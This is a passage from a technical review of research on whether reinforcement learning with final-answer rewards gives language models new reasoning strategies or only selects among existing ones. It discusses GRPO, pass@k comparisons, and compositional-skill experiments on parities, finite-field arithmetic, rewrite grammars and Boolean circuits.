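A trainer who knows the intermediate steps can also reward them directly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried this with a network that received several small images, each containing a line, and had to decide whether the number of upward-sloping lines was odd or even. One version learned only from the final answer, and the other also learned from the correct slope of each line. The second did better after 2,500 training steps than the first after 20,000. The difference grew quickly with the number of images, until the first version made no progress.

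Wies and colleagues proved in 2023 that recurrent networks, an older type that reads its input one item at a time, can learn large parities efficiently when the trainer supplies intermediate results. Kim and Suzuki extended this to a simple transformer. They divided the problem into a tree, so that the network finds the parity of two secret bits, then combines two such results, and so on. With 32 secret bits out of 64, there are about 1.8 × 10^18 possible subsets. The tree replaces the search through those subsets with 31 smaller searches, each for the right pair among at most 4,371.

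Kim and Suzuki proved that their transformer can learn any such parity in one gradient step if the trainer supplies the correct earlier results at each stage, which is called teacher forcing. Without teacher forcing, it needs log₂ *k* steps for *k* secret bits (five steps for 32 bits), provided that an extra check blocks later stages until the earlier ones work. Even then, they graded every intermediate result.

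They also compared four ways of training on 100,000 strings of 64 bits. All four let the transformer compute intermediate results, but one graded only the final answer. That version never did better than guessing, and using several layers instead did not help. The versions with teacher forcing and with the extra check both solved the task. The fourth version, which graded the intermediate results but had neither aid, improved at the intermediate steps but never at the final answer, because its early errors spoiled the later stages.

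A chain of thought therefore gives a network more computing power and gives a trainer intermediate steps to grade before the final answer. In Kim and Suzuki's experiment, the extra computing power did not help unless the trainer graded those steps.

However, they gave their transformer a good deal of help. They built in the operation that combines two bits, so training only had to determine which bits to combine. The trainer must also already know the secret positions to supply the right intermediate results.

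Sometimes a capacity that a network learned for another purpose can do the same job, which resembles co-option in evolution. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) studies an easier version of parity, in which every position counts, so there is no secret subset to find. It proves that gradient descent with teacher forcing can train a one-layer transformer to solve this task step by step. It also shows that a transformer trained only on a simpler task, called even pairs, can solve parity without further training if it is applied repeatedly to its own answers.

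### What parity adds to the availability objection

Parity supports a version of the objection that applies even if gradient descent is not a form of selection. A network can have enough units to represent a capacity, and the trainer can reward every correct answer, while the gradients give almost no indication of how to change the weights. The search space then contains a suitable variant, but this does not help training find it.

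But to use this version of the argument against a particular capacity, a critic has to show that partly correct attempts get almost no credit. Parities are unusual in giving no partial credit, which is why theorists study them. Barak and colleagues leave open how far practical tasks, such as writing programs, contain parts that resemble parities.

The answer may also differ between the stages of a language model's training. In pretraining, the model predicts each piece of a worked solution after reading the correct pieces before it, a method called teacher forcing. Reinforcement learning that checks only the final answer is closer to the version of Kim and Suzuki's experiment that never did better than guessing.

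## Evidence that reinforcement learning selects among what a model can already do

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker usually grades only the final answer, and the model itself must write every solution that is rewarded. If the availability objection is right, this training should therefore make a model better at what it already does without giving it anything new. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this prediction, most by comparing a model's answers before and after training.

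### How one problem changes the model

Most of these experiments use a training rule called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem, it works as follows:

1. The model samples a group of answers, often eight.
2. The check gives each answer a reward *r*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program calculates the advantage of each answer, which is (*r* − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).
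4. A gradient step makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

An older method trained a second network to estimate how much reward to expect on each problem. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which requires much less computation.

Suppose two of the eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

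If all eight answers are wrong, every *r* is 0 and so is the average, which makes every *r* minus the average 0. The standard deviation is also 0, but programs usually add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. The same happens when all eight answers are right. DAPO, a popular variant that *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes, keeps only groups with at least one right answer and one wrong one.

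If a model solves a problem only once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight attempts will contain a success, so the problem will almost never contribute to training.

### Comparing models on many attempts

If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more common, a base model should match the trained model when given enough attempts. Suppose a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each of a hundred problems, and training raises this to 50 per cent on eighty of them but reduces it to zero on the other twenty. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 40 per cent on average and the base model 2 per cent. With 256 attempts, the trained model solves 80 per cent and the base model more than 99 per cent.

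Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this pattern using pass@k, the share of problems solved within *k* attempts. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, and compared them to versions that other researchers had trained by RLVR. The six sets of problems ranged from primary-school word problems to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The largest *k* was 128 for some sets and 1,024 for others. Yue and colleagues also tested programming and questions about diagrams.

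The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them once the number of attempts, *k*, reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at *k* = 128. The programming and diagram questions showed the same trend.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-weight model themselves and tested it as training went on. These are its results on competition problems that it had not trained on:

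| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The loss in the last column is less consistent than the gain in the middle one. In a comparison of six reinforcement learning methods, three ended slightly above the base model's 69.1 per cent with 256 attempts and three ended below it. On an easier set, all six ended slightly above the base model. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that RLVR adds little to what a model can solve in many attempts than that it always reduces what the model can solve.

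The individual problems each model solved also suggest that reinforcement learning selects among existing abilities. One base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a batch of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved 19 of those.

Yue and colleagues then asked whether the base model might have written the trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive fragment of a text. For the two AIME problems they sampled, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity under the base model as the more predictable of the base model's own solutions. This is weaker evidence than the lists, because perplexity averages over the whole text. If a solution has 1,000 fragments and the base model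 gives one essential fragment a probability of one in a thousand, that fragment raises the perplexity by only 0.7 per cent.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR helps a model find solutions it could already produce and does not give it fundamentally new ways of reasoning. Their conclusion covers only current methods, and reinforcement learning has produced new strategies elsewhere. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch and came to play better than any human. Yue and colleagues point out that language allows far more possible moves than Go does. A model that departs at random from what it learned in pretraining will mostly write nonsense, so it earns rewards by staying close to what it learned. They suggest that better exploration, longer training or repeated interaction with an environment might change this. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base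 model still overtook the trained one.

### Answers with a probability of zero

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, turned the availability objection into a theorem about this kind of training. Let *q*(*y*) be the probability that the base model gives answer *y*, and π(*y*) the probability after training. If training uses only answers that the model samples, then

if *q*(*y*) = 0, then π(*y*) = 0.

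A model never samples an answer to which it assigns zero probability, so that answer never receives a reward, however good it is. Similarly, under the replicator equation, a variant whose share of the population is zero stays at zero.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the condition rarely holds, because a language model gives every answer some probability unless the sampling program discards unlikely fragments. Yue and colleagues did discard them in their tests, sampling only from the most likely fragments that together had 95 per cent of the probability. Without such a cut-off, the theorem rules out no answers, so Wu and colleagues also consider answers whose probability is below a small threshold, such as one in 10,000, which training will seldom sample.

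They also derive what ideal training would do to the remaining answers if it stayed as close as possible to the base model while reaching a given level of reward:

π(*y*) is proportional to *q*(*y*) × e^(β*r*),

where *r* is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and β is larger when reward matters more relative to staying close. Suppose a base model gives one correct solution 3 per cent of the time, another 1 per cent, and wrong answers the other 96 per cent. With β = 3, the correct solutions rise to about 34 and 11 per cent. As β grows without limit, they approach 75 and 25 per cent. The wrong answers disappear, but the first solution is still three times as common as the second. This is selection in a very pure form.

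The formula does not, however, explain why trained models sometimes solve fewer problems. Under ideal training with a very large β, even a solution that the base model found once in a million attempts would become almost certain, provided it was the only correct one. But real training estimates what to reward from a few samples, and each change to the weights affects many answers at once.

Wu and colleagues measured the losses in a model with 1.5 billion weights over 300 steps of DAPO training. The models were given 256 attempts at each of 675 olympiad problems. The base model solved 594. The trained model solved 5 that the base model had not, and failed to solve 61 that the base model had. Some changes would occur by chance, since a problem that a model solves once in 256 attempts on average will go unsolved in a full set of 256 about 37 per cent of the time. But if training had changed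 nothing, chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it might explain the 5 gains but cannot explain why there were so many more losses.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that models improved mostly on problems where correct solutions had been likely from the start. Where correct solutions were rare, training tended to make them rarer and strengthen the base model's confident wrong answers. *Locked at the Entrance* (2026) traces such losses to the beginning of the solution. It compares how probable 1,530 valid solutions were for the model early and late in training, using arithmetic problems that can be solved in several ways. The largest drop in probability came at the first number, which commits the model to one family of solutions. Training had made the model less likely to start on the alternatives, but had not damaged its ability to carry them out. In such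 cases, the model keeps most of the skill behind a behaviour that it no longer produces within any practical number of attempts.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A base model with a thousand attempts might also get a right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 64 per cent of the problems with 1,024 attempts at each. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k is a poor measure of reasoning. They propose counting an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct.

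Checking the reasoning by hand would have taken too long, so they used another language model as the judge, after confirming its reliability on a sample. They compared a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained by DAPO. The base model catches up at moderately large *k* on the ordinary measure, but the trained model stayed ahead on their measure at every *k* up to 1,024.

Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 5 per cent of its attempts, and that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 per cent of the time and unsound reasoning 10 per cent. The average reward is 0.14. About two thirds of the right answers come from unsound reasoning, but the average advantage under GRPO is 2.2 for a sound attempt and −0.1 for an unsound one, so training should make sound reasoning more common. Their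 proof assumes that the group contains both right and wrong answers, and training can reinforce sound reasoning only if the model sometimes produces it. The explanation is therefore compatible with the availability objection, because it covers only how selection favours good reasoning that is already available.

Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand, since a model can reach a right answer by luck. On primary-school problems that a model got right in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts, the base model had at least one correctly reasoned solution for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For the AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any working. Among the hardest of those left, the base model had sound reasoning for 5 of 6 solved problems, leaving aside one unclear case, and the trained model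 for 4 of 6. The base models also overtook the trained ones at programming, where it is hard to succeed by luck because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

The hand checks make it unlikely that luck explains most of the base models' successes, but they cover only a few dozen problems. Wen and colleagues checked far more solutions, but with a judge that could make mistakes or grade the base model's less orderly writing more harshly. Both results may be correct for the models tested. Researchers have to infer what a base model can do from a limited number of attempts, because nobody knows exactly what it learned in pretraining.

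### Teaching a model one strategy or two

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reduced this uncertainty by choosing which strategies to teach a model before reinforcement learning. They used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, where each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 11, so 7 + 10 gives 6. In this system, called a finite field, multiplying by any number except 0 can be undone by another multiplication. For example, multiplying by 3 undoes multiplying by 4, because 3 × 4 is 12, which leaves a remainder of 1. Each problem also gave the numbers new code names, so that the model could rely less on arithmetic it already knew.

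There were two types of problem. An evaluation problem might be to find the result of starting with 7, adding 3, adding 10 and multiplying by 4. An inversion problem would be to find the starting number, given the same operations and the result.

The researchers taught two strategies, both of which can solve either type of problem, though each is awkward for one type. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which is easy for evaluation: 7 becomes 10, then 9, then 3. For inversion, forward reasoning has to carry an unknown *x* through every step, reach the equation 4*x* + 8 = 3, and solve it. Backward reasoning starts from the end and undoes each operation, which is easy for inversion: 3 becomes 9, then 10, then 7. For evaluation, backward reasoning has to carry the unknown.

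Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 2,048 worked examples with two to five operations each. One version saw only forward reasoning, another saw only backward reasoning, and the third saw both, with the strategy picked at random for each problem. After this training, all three solved about 80 per cent of new problems of the same length. The researchers then trained each version by reinforcement learning with GRPO on problems with six to nine operations, basing the reward only on the final answer. They repeated the whole procedure three times.

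The forward-only model levelled off near 60 per cent and the backward-only model near 50, while the model that had seen both reached at least 95 per cent. The accuracy of each version on problems with six to nine operations, with one attempt, was:

| Strategy taught | Type of problem | Before reinforcement learning | After practice on 2–5 operations | After practice on 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
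| Forward | Evaluation | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Forward | Inversion | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward | Evaluation | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Backward | Inversion | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |

The model that had seen both strategies succeeded mainly by learning which one to use. It first chose between them roughly at random, but within about 40 training steps it was using forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. The reward did not specify which strategy to use, but the right choice led to more correct answers.

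The single-strategy models had the same architecture and the same rewards, so a network of this kind can express both strategies. Yet neither model learned the other strategy through reinforcement learning. Both still received some rewards on their awkward type of problem, so a complete lack of rewards can't explain this. They scored about 11 per cent on those problems, compared with the 9 per cent expected from guessing among 11 possible answers. If all those problems were equally hard, about 60 per cent of groups of eight answers would have contained at least one right answer. But rewarding a lucky answer gives a model no information about a better method.

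The word "selection" describes another result in the table less well. The backward-only model improved from 39 to 96 per cent on inversion without changing its strategy. If its errors were independent and the average problem had seven or eight operations, its accuracy on individual steps rose from about 88 per cent to more than 99 per cent. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy improvement, and it happened only when the practice problems were harder than the worked examples. The model already had the method, which usually failed on long problems, and reinforcement learning made it reliable.

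Training that selects among existing strategies can also appear to create new ones. When the researchers made 90 per cent of the practice problems evaluation problems, the model that could use both strategies came to use forward reasoning about 90 per cent of the time. Someone who saw only its answers might have thought that training had produced a new style of reasoning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that this may help explain the "aha moments" when the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 stops and reconsiders its work.

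A further experiment tested composition, or combining separate skills, on problems where each part required the answer to the one before. When the worked examples included some two-part problems, reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's results on problems with three to five parts. When they included none, it brought no improvement, even though the model could already do the individual parts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with an earlier study by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning taught a model to compose skills it already had.

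These results come from one small model on one artificial task, although the main pattern also appeared when the researchers used 13 numbers instead of 11. Repeated training on a single strategy may also have made other strategies rarer than they would be after ordinary pretraining. Even when the model had both strategies, success could also depend on details of the training procedure. With a step size five times larger, the model that had both ended near 50 per cent in three of the four settings the researchers tried.

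### Where the trained model departs from the base model

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the choices that make a trained model better. They trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 base model with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. The trained model's answers were twice as long as the base model's and less varied. They consistently began with "Alright, I have this problem" and used "Wait" nearly six times each on average, compared with 0.3 times for the base model.

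To find out which changes mattered, Zhang and colleagues let the two models write answers together. At each step, both models identified the most likely next fragment. If they agreed, the base model sampled the next fragment as usual. If they disagreed, the program inserted the trained model's first choice. The program did this for only about 4 per cent of fragments, but it raised accuracy to 18.4 per cent, achieving about nine tenths of the gain from training.

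When the researchers forced the base model to begin with "Alright" and let it write the rest, its accuracy rose to 13.2 per cent, an increase that made up 35 per cent of the gain. This part of the improvement required no skill that the base model lacked, since it wrote everything after the first word.

The later choices contributed more, and the researchers could not reproduce them with simple rules. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at points where the trained model often did reduced its accuracy to 4.5 per cent. In another test, they began with "Alright" and used the base model's likeliest fragment wherever the two models disagreed, which gave an accuracy of 14.7 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore came from the trained model's choices at those points, and little came from choosing the likeliest fragment instead of sampling.

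Making the base model favour its own likely answers more strongly did not produce the gain either. Power sampling does this by raising the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and rescaling the results, so that likely answers become much likelier. It helped somewhat on an easier set of problems but brought no consistent gain on the AIME. Power sampling uses no information about which answers are right. If reinforcement learning selects among existing behaviours, it uses the rewards to tell good ones from bad, and the base model's confidence is a poor substitute for them.

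The trained model supplied 4 per cent of the fragments in the combined answers, or roughly 250 of the 6,200 in an average answer. None of these was the base model's first choice, so it would have given each a probability of at most one half. The chance that it would have made all 250 choices by itself is therefore less than one in 10^75. But it may not have needed all of them to answer correctly. In successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three quarters of the substitutions only changed ordinary wording, and the experiment does not show how many of the others were necessary.

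With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6 per cent of the problems and the trained model 61.4 per cent, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. When the two models wrote answers together, they solved 67.5 per cent. The lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but the lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues' result shows a weakness in using pass@k to decide what a model has learned, because the trained model's choices were more useful in the base model's more varied answers than the trained model's own score with 256 attempts would suggest. They do not claim that training created solutions the base model could never have found.

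## Evidence that reinforcement learning builds new strategies from old skills

A model can have every skill that a problem such as long multiplication requires and still almost never solve it. If it gets each of ten steps right half the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5^10 = 1/1,024). If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90 per cent, it will solve the problem about one time in three.

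The rewards for this improvement can come from problems with fewer than ten steps. If the model samples groups of eight answers to a ten-step problem, fewer than one group in a hundred will contain a right answer, so there is almost nothing to reinforce. But the same model solves a two-step problem a quarter of the time, and nine groups in ten will contain both right and wrong answers. Training on short problems could therefore help the model learn to solve long ones. Since 2025, several research teams have tested whether reinforcement learning can build long solutions, or new methods, out of skills that a model already has.

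### Practice on single steps

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for 100 steps on problems with one operation, then tested them on problems with two to five. The problems used four algebraic systems written in unfamiliar symbols, so that the models could not rely on remembered answers. In one system, each code has three letters, and combining two codes means adding the alphabet positions of their corresponding letters, with A as 0 and a return to A after Z. For example, ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB.

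Before training, the models failed some of these test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6 per cent of those problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60 per cent. A model's accuracy on a long problem was closely related to the product of its accuracies on the separate steps, as expected from the arithmetic.

Wang and colleagues call this a new capability because they define capability by whether a model can solve a problem within a practical number of attempts. But 128 failures are weak evidence that a solution was absent. In their example, a model gets each of five steps right 30 per cent of the time, so it solves the problem 0.24 per cent of the time. It would fail all 128 attempts about 73 per cent of the time, but given 1,024 attempts, it would succeed at least once about 92 per cent of the time.

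After the training, the Llama and Gemma models were worse at some single operations they had already mastered, though the Qwen models mostly were not. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which can rise even while particular skills decline.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, September 2026) found much less benefit from training on single steps. Its problems used operations on data structures, which are ways of organising information in a computer. A single-step problem might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A longer problem might then delete the first item and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. One version of each model trained only on single operations, while another trained on whole sequences for the same number of training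 steps.

Training on single operations often made the models better at those operations but brought little or no improvement on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on sequences improved both. The difference was greatest in a task that required computing several branches and merging their results. The models were nearly perfect at the individual steps of this task, but as the task got longer, the models trained only on single steps soon fell to almost zero accuracy on the whole task.

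He and colleagues explain this with a bound on how often a model will fail a task with *T* steps:

chance of failure ≤ *C* × ε,

where ε is the model's error rate on the single-step practice problems. To find *C*, take each situation that can arise in the long task, divide the number of times it is expected to arise before any mistake by its share of the practice problems, and use the largest result. If the model has some chance of reaching every step without a mistake, *C* is at least *T*. With a 1 per cent error rate and 30 steps, the bound therefore allows a failure rate of 30 per cent or more. If the long task includes situations that never occur in practice, such as a choice between several unfinished branches, there is no bound at all, and even a model that makes no mistakes in practice could fail.

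The two studies probably differ because their models had different weaknesses. Wang and colleagues used unfamiliar operations and at most five steps, so better accuracy on each step could make a large difference. He and colleagues used some operations the models could already do almost perfectly, so the remaining difficulty was switching between operations and tracking intermediate results.

### Learning to combine known functions

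Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, separated a model's knowledge of individual functions from its ability to combine them. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "letter" becomes "leter". Another reverses a string, so applying it to "leter" gives "retel".

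A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights first learned the functions one at a time. It answered problems with the definitions in the prompt, and the researchers then trained it on its correct answers with the definitions removed. During reinforcement learning, the prompts gave only the functions' names, and the model received a reward for the right final string. The researchers then tested it on combinations of functions that it had not practised during reinforcement learning.

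After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model solved about 90 per cent of one-function problems, fewer than 25 per cent of two-function problems and almost no three-function problems. Applying the functions in turn with 90 per cent accuracy would have solved 81 per cent of the two-function problems and 73 per cent of the three-function problems. In more than half of its answers to three-function problems, the model ignored how the functions were combined, for example by analysing only one of them.

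Reinforcement learning on two-function problems raised the model's accuracy from 5 to about 30 per cent on problems with three functions and from 1 to 15 per cent on problems with four, although the model had practised neither. It stopped ignoring the combination of functions, and most of its mistakes were now about what a single function does.

The researchers also tried rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model only on its own right answers. Trained this way on the same two-function problems, the model reached only 15 per cent accuracy on two functions and never more than 2.6 per cent on three. Reinforcement learning reached 64 per cent on two functions and 27 per cent on three.

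The ability to combine functions also helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target using arithmetic on given numbers. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills solved 17 per cent of puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on the string problems, including two-function ones, raised this to 35 per cent. A model that had the same string training but lacked the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

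These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine its skills. They are weaker evidence that the model could not do this before, since it already solved 5 per cent of the three-function problems. It had also just trained on about 116,000 single-function examples, which may have taught it to use only one function. Reinforcement learning could then have restored a habit the model had acquired in pretraining.

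Similar gains occur with more ordinary problems and larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that the answer to one supplies a value needed in the next. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion weights reached 40 per cent accuracy after reinforcement learning on separate problems and 69 per cent after reinforcement learning on pairs. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 58 and 78 per cent.

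How the parts fit together also affects what a model learns. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown and drew each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. The models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, and puzzles with unfamiliar tree shapes. They mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and still struggled with trees that were deeper on the right.

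### A model whose pretraining is fully known

Nobody can list everything in Llama 3.1's pretraining data, so it is hard to tell whether a method the model uses after reinforcement learning is new. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on data they generated.

The data came from a rewrite grammar, a set of rules for replacing letters with strings. The alphabet had 20 letters, each with one to three possible replacements. For example, the rules might allow *b* to become *dff*, *c* to become *ae*, and *a* to become *bc*. Replacing a letter with its string is an expansion, and turning the string back into the letter is a contraction. No two letters shared a string, so each string could contract to only one letter.

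The model was pretrained on chains of 5 to 50 random expansions and contractions that had no goal. For reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly expanded a single letter, and the model had to write out the steps that led back to that letter. With the rules above, it could turn *dffae* into *bae*, then *bc*, and finally *a*.

The model could write only 256 fragments of text. This was enough for a complete solution by single steps in 60 per cent of the practice problems. Another 20 per cent were one step too long, and the remaining 20 per cent were two steps too long. The test problems included some that were up to five steps too long, so a model could solve them only by taking shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

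- A *macro contraction* does several successive contractions at once, such as turning *bae* directly into *a*.
- A *parallel contraction* does several independent contractions at once, such as turning *dffae* into *bc*.
- A *spurious contraction* does not follow from the rules.

The reward depended only on whether the model used the right format and ended with the right letter, so a model could earn it through a spurious shortcut. Because the researchers knew all the rules, they could check every step afterwards to see how the model had reached its answers.

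Before reinforcement learning, the pretrained model solved 14 of 80 overlong test problems, or 17.5 per cent, with 1,024 attempts at each:

| Steps too long | Problems solved by the pretrained model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 16 |
| 2 | 3 of 16 |
| 3 | 1 of 16 |
| 4 | 0 of 16 |
| 5 | 0 of 16 |

After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems in the two hardest groups with only 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues plot its pass@16 without listing the values, but describe these solutions as reliably accessible. The practice problems were at most two steps too long, so the model had learned to go further than its practice required.

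The shortcuts appeared in order. At first, the model got better at single contractions, which made up most of its successful solutions. Macro contractions began to increase after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single contractions by about 12,500. Parallel contractions became common later still. By the end, most of the model's macro contractions repeated shortcuts from earlier in training, so it was not relying on a new lucky guess each time.

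### Why copying successful answers worked less well

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same problems by rejection fine-tuning. This copy improved faster at first but then levelled off, while the model trained by reinforcement learning kept improving. The difference was greatest on the hardest problems. The copy trained by rejection fine-tuning tried many shortcuts, but most were spurious, so its failure was not due to trying too few.

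A successful answer can contain a spurious step as well as useful ones, and rejection fine-tuning copies all of them. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used here, also learns from the wrong answers to the same problem. Suppose *n* of *G* answers are right, and a certain shortcut occurs in *k*⁺ of the right answers and *k*⁻ of the wrong ones. Ignoring some details of the method, GRPO makes the shortcut more common if

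*k*⁺/*n* − *k*⁻/(*G* − *n*)

is positive, and less common if it is negative.

For example, suppose two answers out of four are right, and a spurious step occurs in one right answer and both wrong ones. The result is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO discourages the step. Rejection fine-tuning discards the two wrong answers and trains the model to copy the step from the right one. With unlimited samples and very small changes to the weights, both methods would push the model in the same direction. They differ in practice because training repeatedly estimates that direction from small groups.

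### What pretraining had to supply

The researchers then varied how often contractions appeared in the pretraining data. For a word that allows three expansions and one contraction, all four steps were equally likely at the lowest setting, so the chance of a contraction was 25 per cent. The usual setting gave each contraction four times the weight of an expansion, which raised the chance to 57 per cent. Higher settings also produced longer runs of contractions.

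Models pretrained at the lowest setting never reliably developed macro or parallel contractions during reinforcement learning. At higher settings, valid shortcuts appeared earlier and became more common. To test whether the number of contractions or their arrangement was responsible, the researchers made another dataset with about as many contractions as an intermediate setting but fewer in succession. A model pretrained on this dataset did about as badly as one pretrained at the lowest setting.

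This result supports part of the availability objection. All these models were pretrained on the same kinds of single step and later received the same rewards, but only some developed the shortcuts, which appeared in none of their pretraining data. The successful models had been pretrained on enough sequences of consecutive contractions to learn to carry out a longer reduction, which reinforcement learning could then compress.

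### The same experiment with Boolean circuits

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. The model had to simplify Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates that work on zeros and ones. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, so B XOR B is always 0 and A XOR 0 is A. A step-by-step solution to A XOR (B XOR B) first replaces B XOR B with 0 and then simplifies A XOR 0 to A, whereas a macro step goes directly to A.

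The model first learned to remove one gate at a time, with unfamiliar symbols in place of the gates' names. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only the final answer, with a limit of 128 fragments. With 16 attempts per circuit, the trained model solved 27 of the 40 circuits that were one line too long, 20 of the 40 that were two lines too long, 6 of the 40 that were three lines too long, and 4 of the 40 that were four lines too long. Every step in these solutions was valid.

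The researchers also checked which shortcuts the model used on test circuits. The practice problems had required two of these shortcuts, and the model applied them correctly in every circuit where they were useful (20 for one, 22 for the other). It also applied a related shortcut, which practice had not required, in 7 of 9 circuits. But it did not use a different kind, which simplifies (X AND Y) OR X to X, in any of the 11 circuits where it would have helped. The model had learned something more general than the shortcuts it needed in practice, but this did not extend to every valid simplification.

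Qwen3-4B probably encountered Boolean algebra in pretraining, and it may have used that knowledge even though the names of the gates were hidden. The grammar experiment is therefore better evidence that the shortcuts were new. The circuit experiment shows that the process is not limited to a small model trained on an artificial language.

### A new capacity or an old one made usable

The pretrained grammar model failed all 32,768 attempts at the 32 hardest problems, but after reinforcement learning it could solve them. The availability objection fails here if "variant" means a complete solution to a hard problem, because training could start by rewarding solutions to easier problems instead.

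Some of those solutions already contained shortcuts. Within 64 attempts, the pretrained model solved half of the problems that were one step too long, which it could not have done by single steps alone. Some of its shortcuts may have been spurious, but valid ones only had to occur occasionally for reinforcement learning to make them more common. This resembles the evolution of EQU in the Avida experiments, where rewards for simpler functions preserved parts that EQU later used.

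Whether the result counts as a new capacity depends partly on how many attempts the model gets. A researcher who gave a model 64 attempts at the ten-step problem would probably say that training had created the ability, while one who gave it 1,024 would probably say that the ability was already there.

Training that only makes familiar steps more accurate has arguably made an old capacity usable. The grammar model also came to rely on a kind of step that its pretraining data never contained, and it used those steps repeatedly on problems it had previously failed. If a capacity means being able to solve such problems reliably, the trained model had a new one, though it was made from old parts.

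### Why other studies found no new strategies

Several experiments seem to contradict these results. In *Select and Improve*, reinforcement learning did not teach a model to combine skills unless the model had already seen some combined examples. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills became good at those skills but usually failed when a problem required two together. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) concludes from program-writing experiments that reinforcement learning preserves the ability to combine operations but does not extend it to longer combinations.

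The experiments differ in what the models could do beforehand and what they practised:

| Study | Skills taught or already present | Reinforcement learning practice | Result on combined problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Single functions | Almost no success with three functions |
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Pairs of functions | From 5% to about 30% with three functions |
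| He and colleagues | General language-model skills | Single operations | Little or no gain on mixed sequences |
| He and colleagues | General language-model skills | Sequences of operations | Clear gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Separate parts | Problems with 3–5 parts | No gain |
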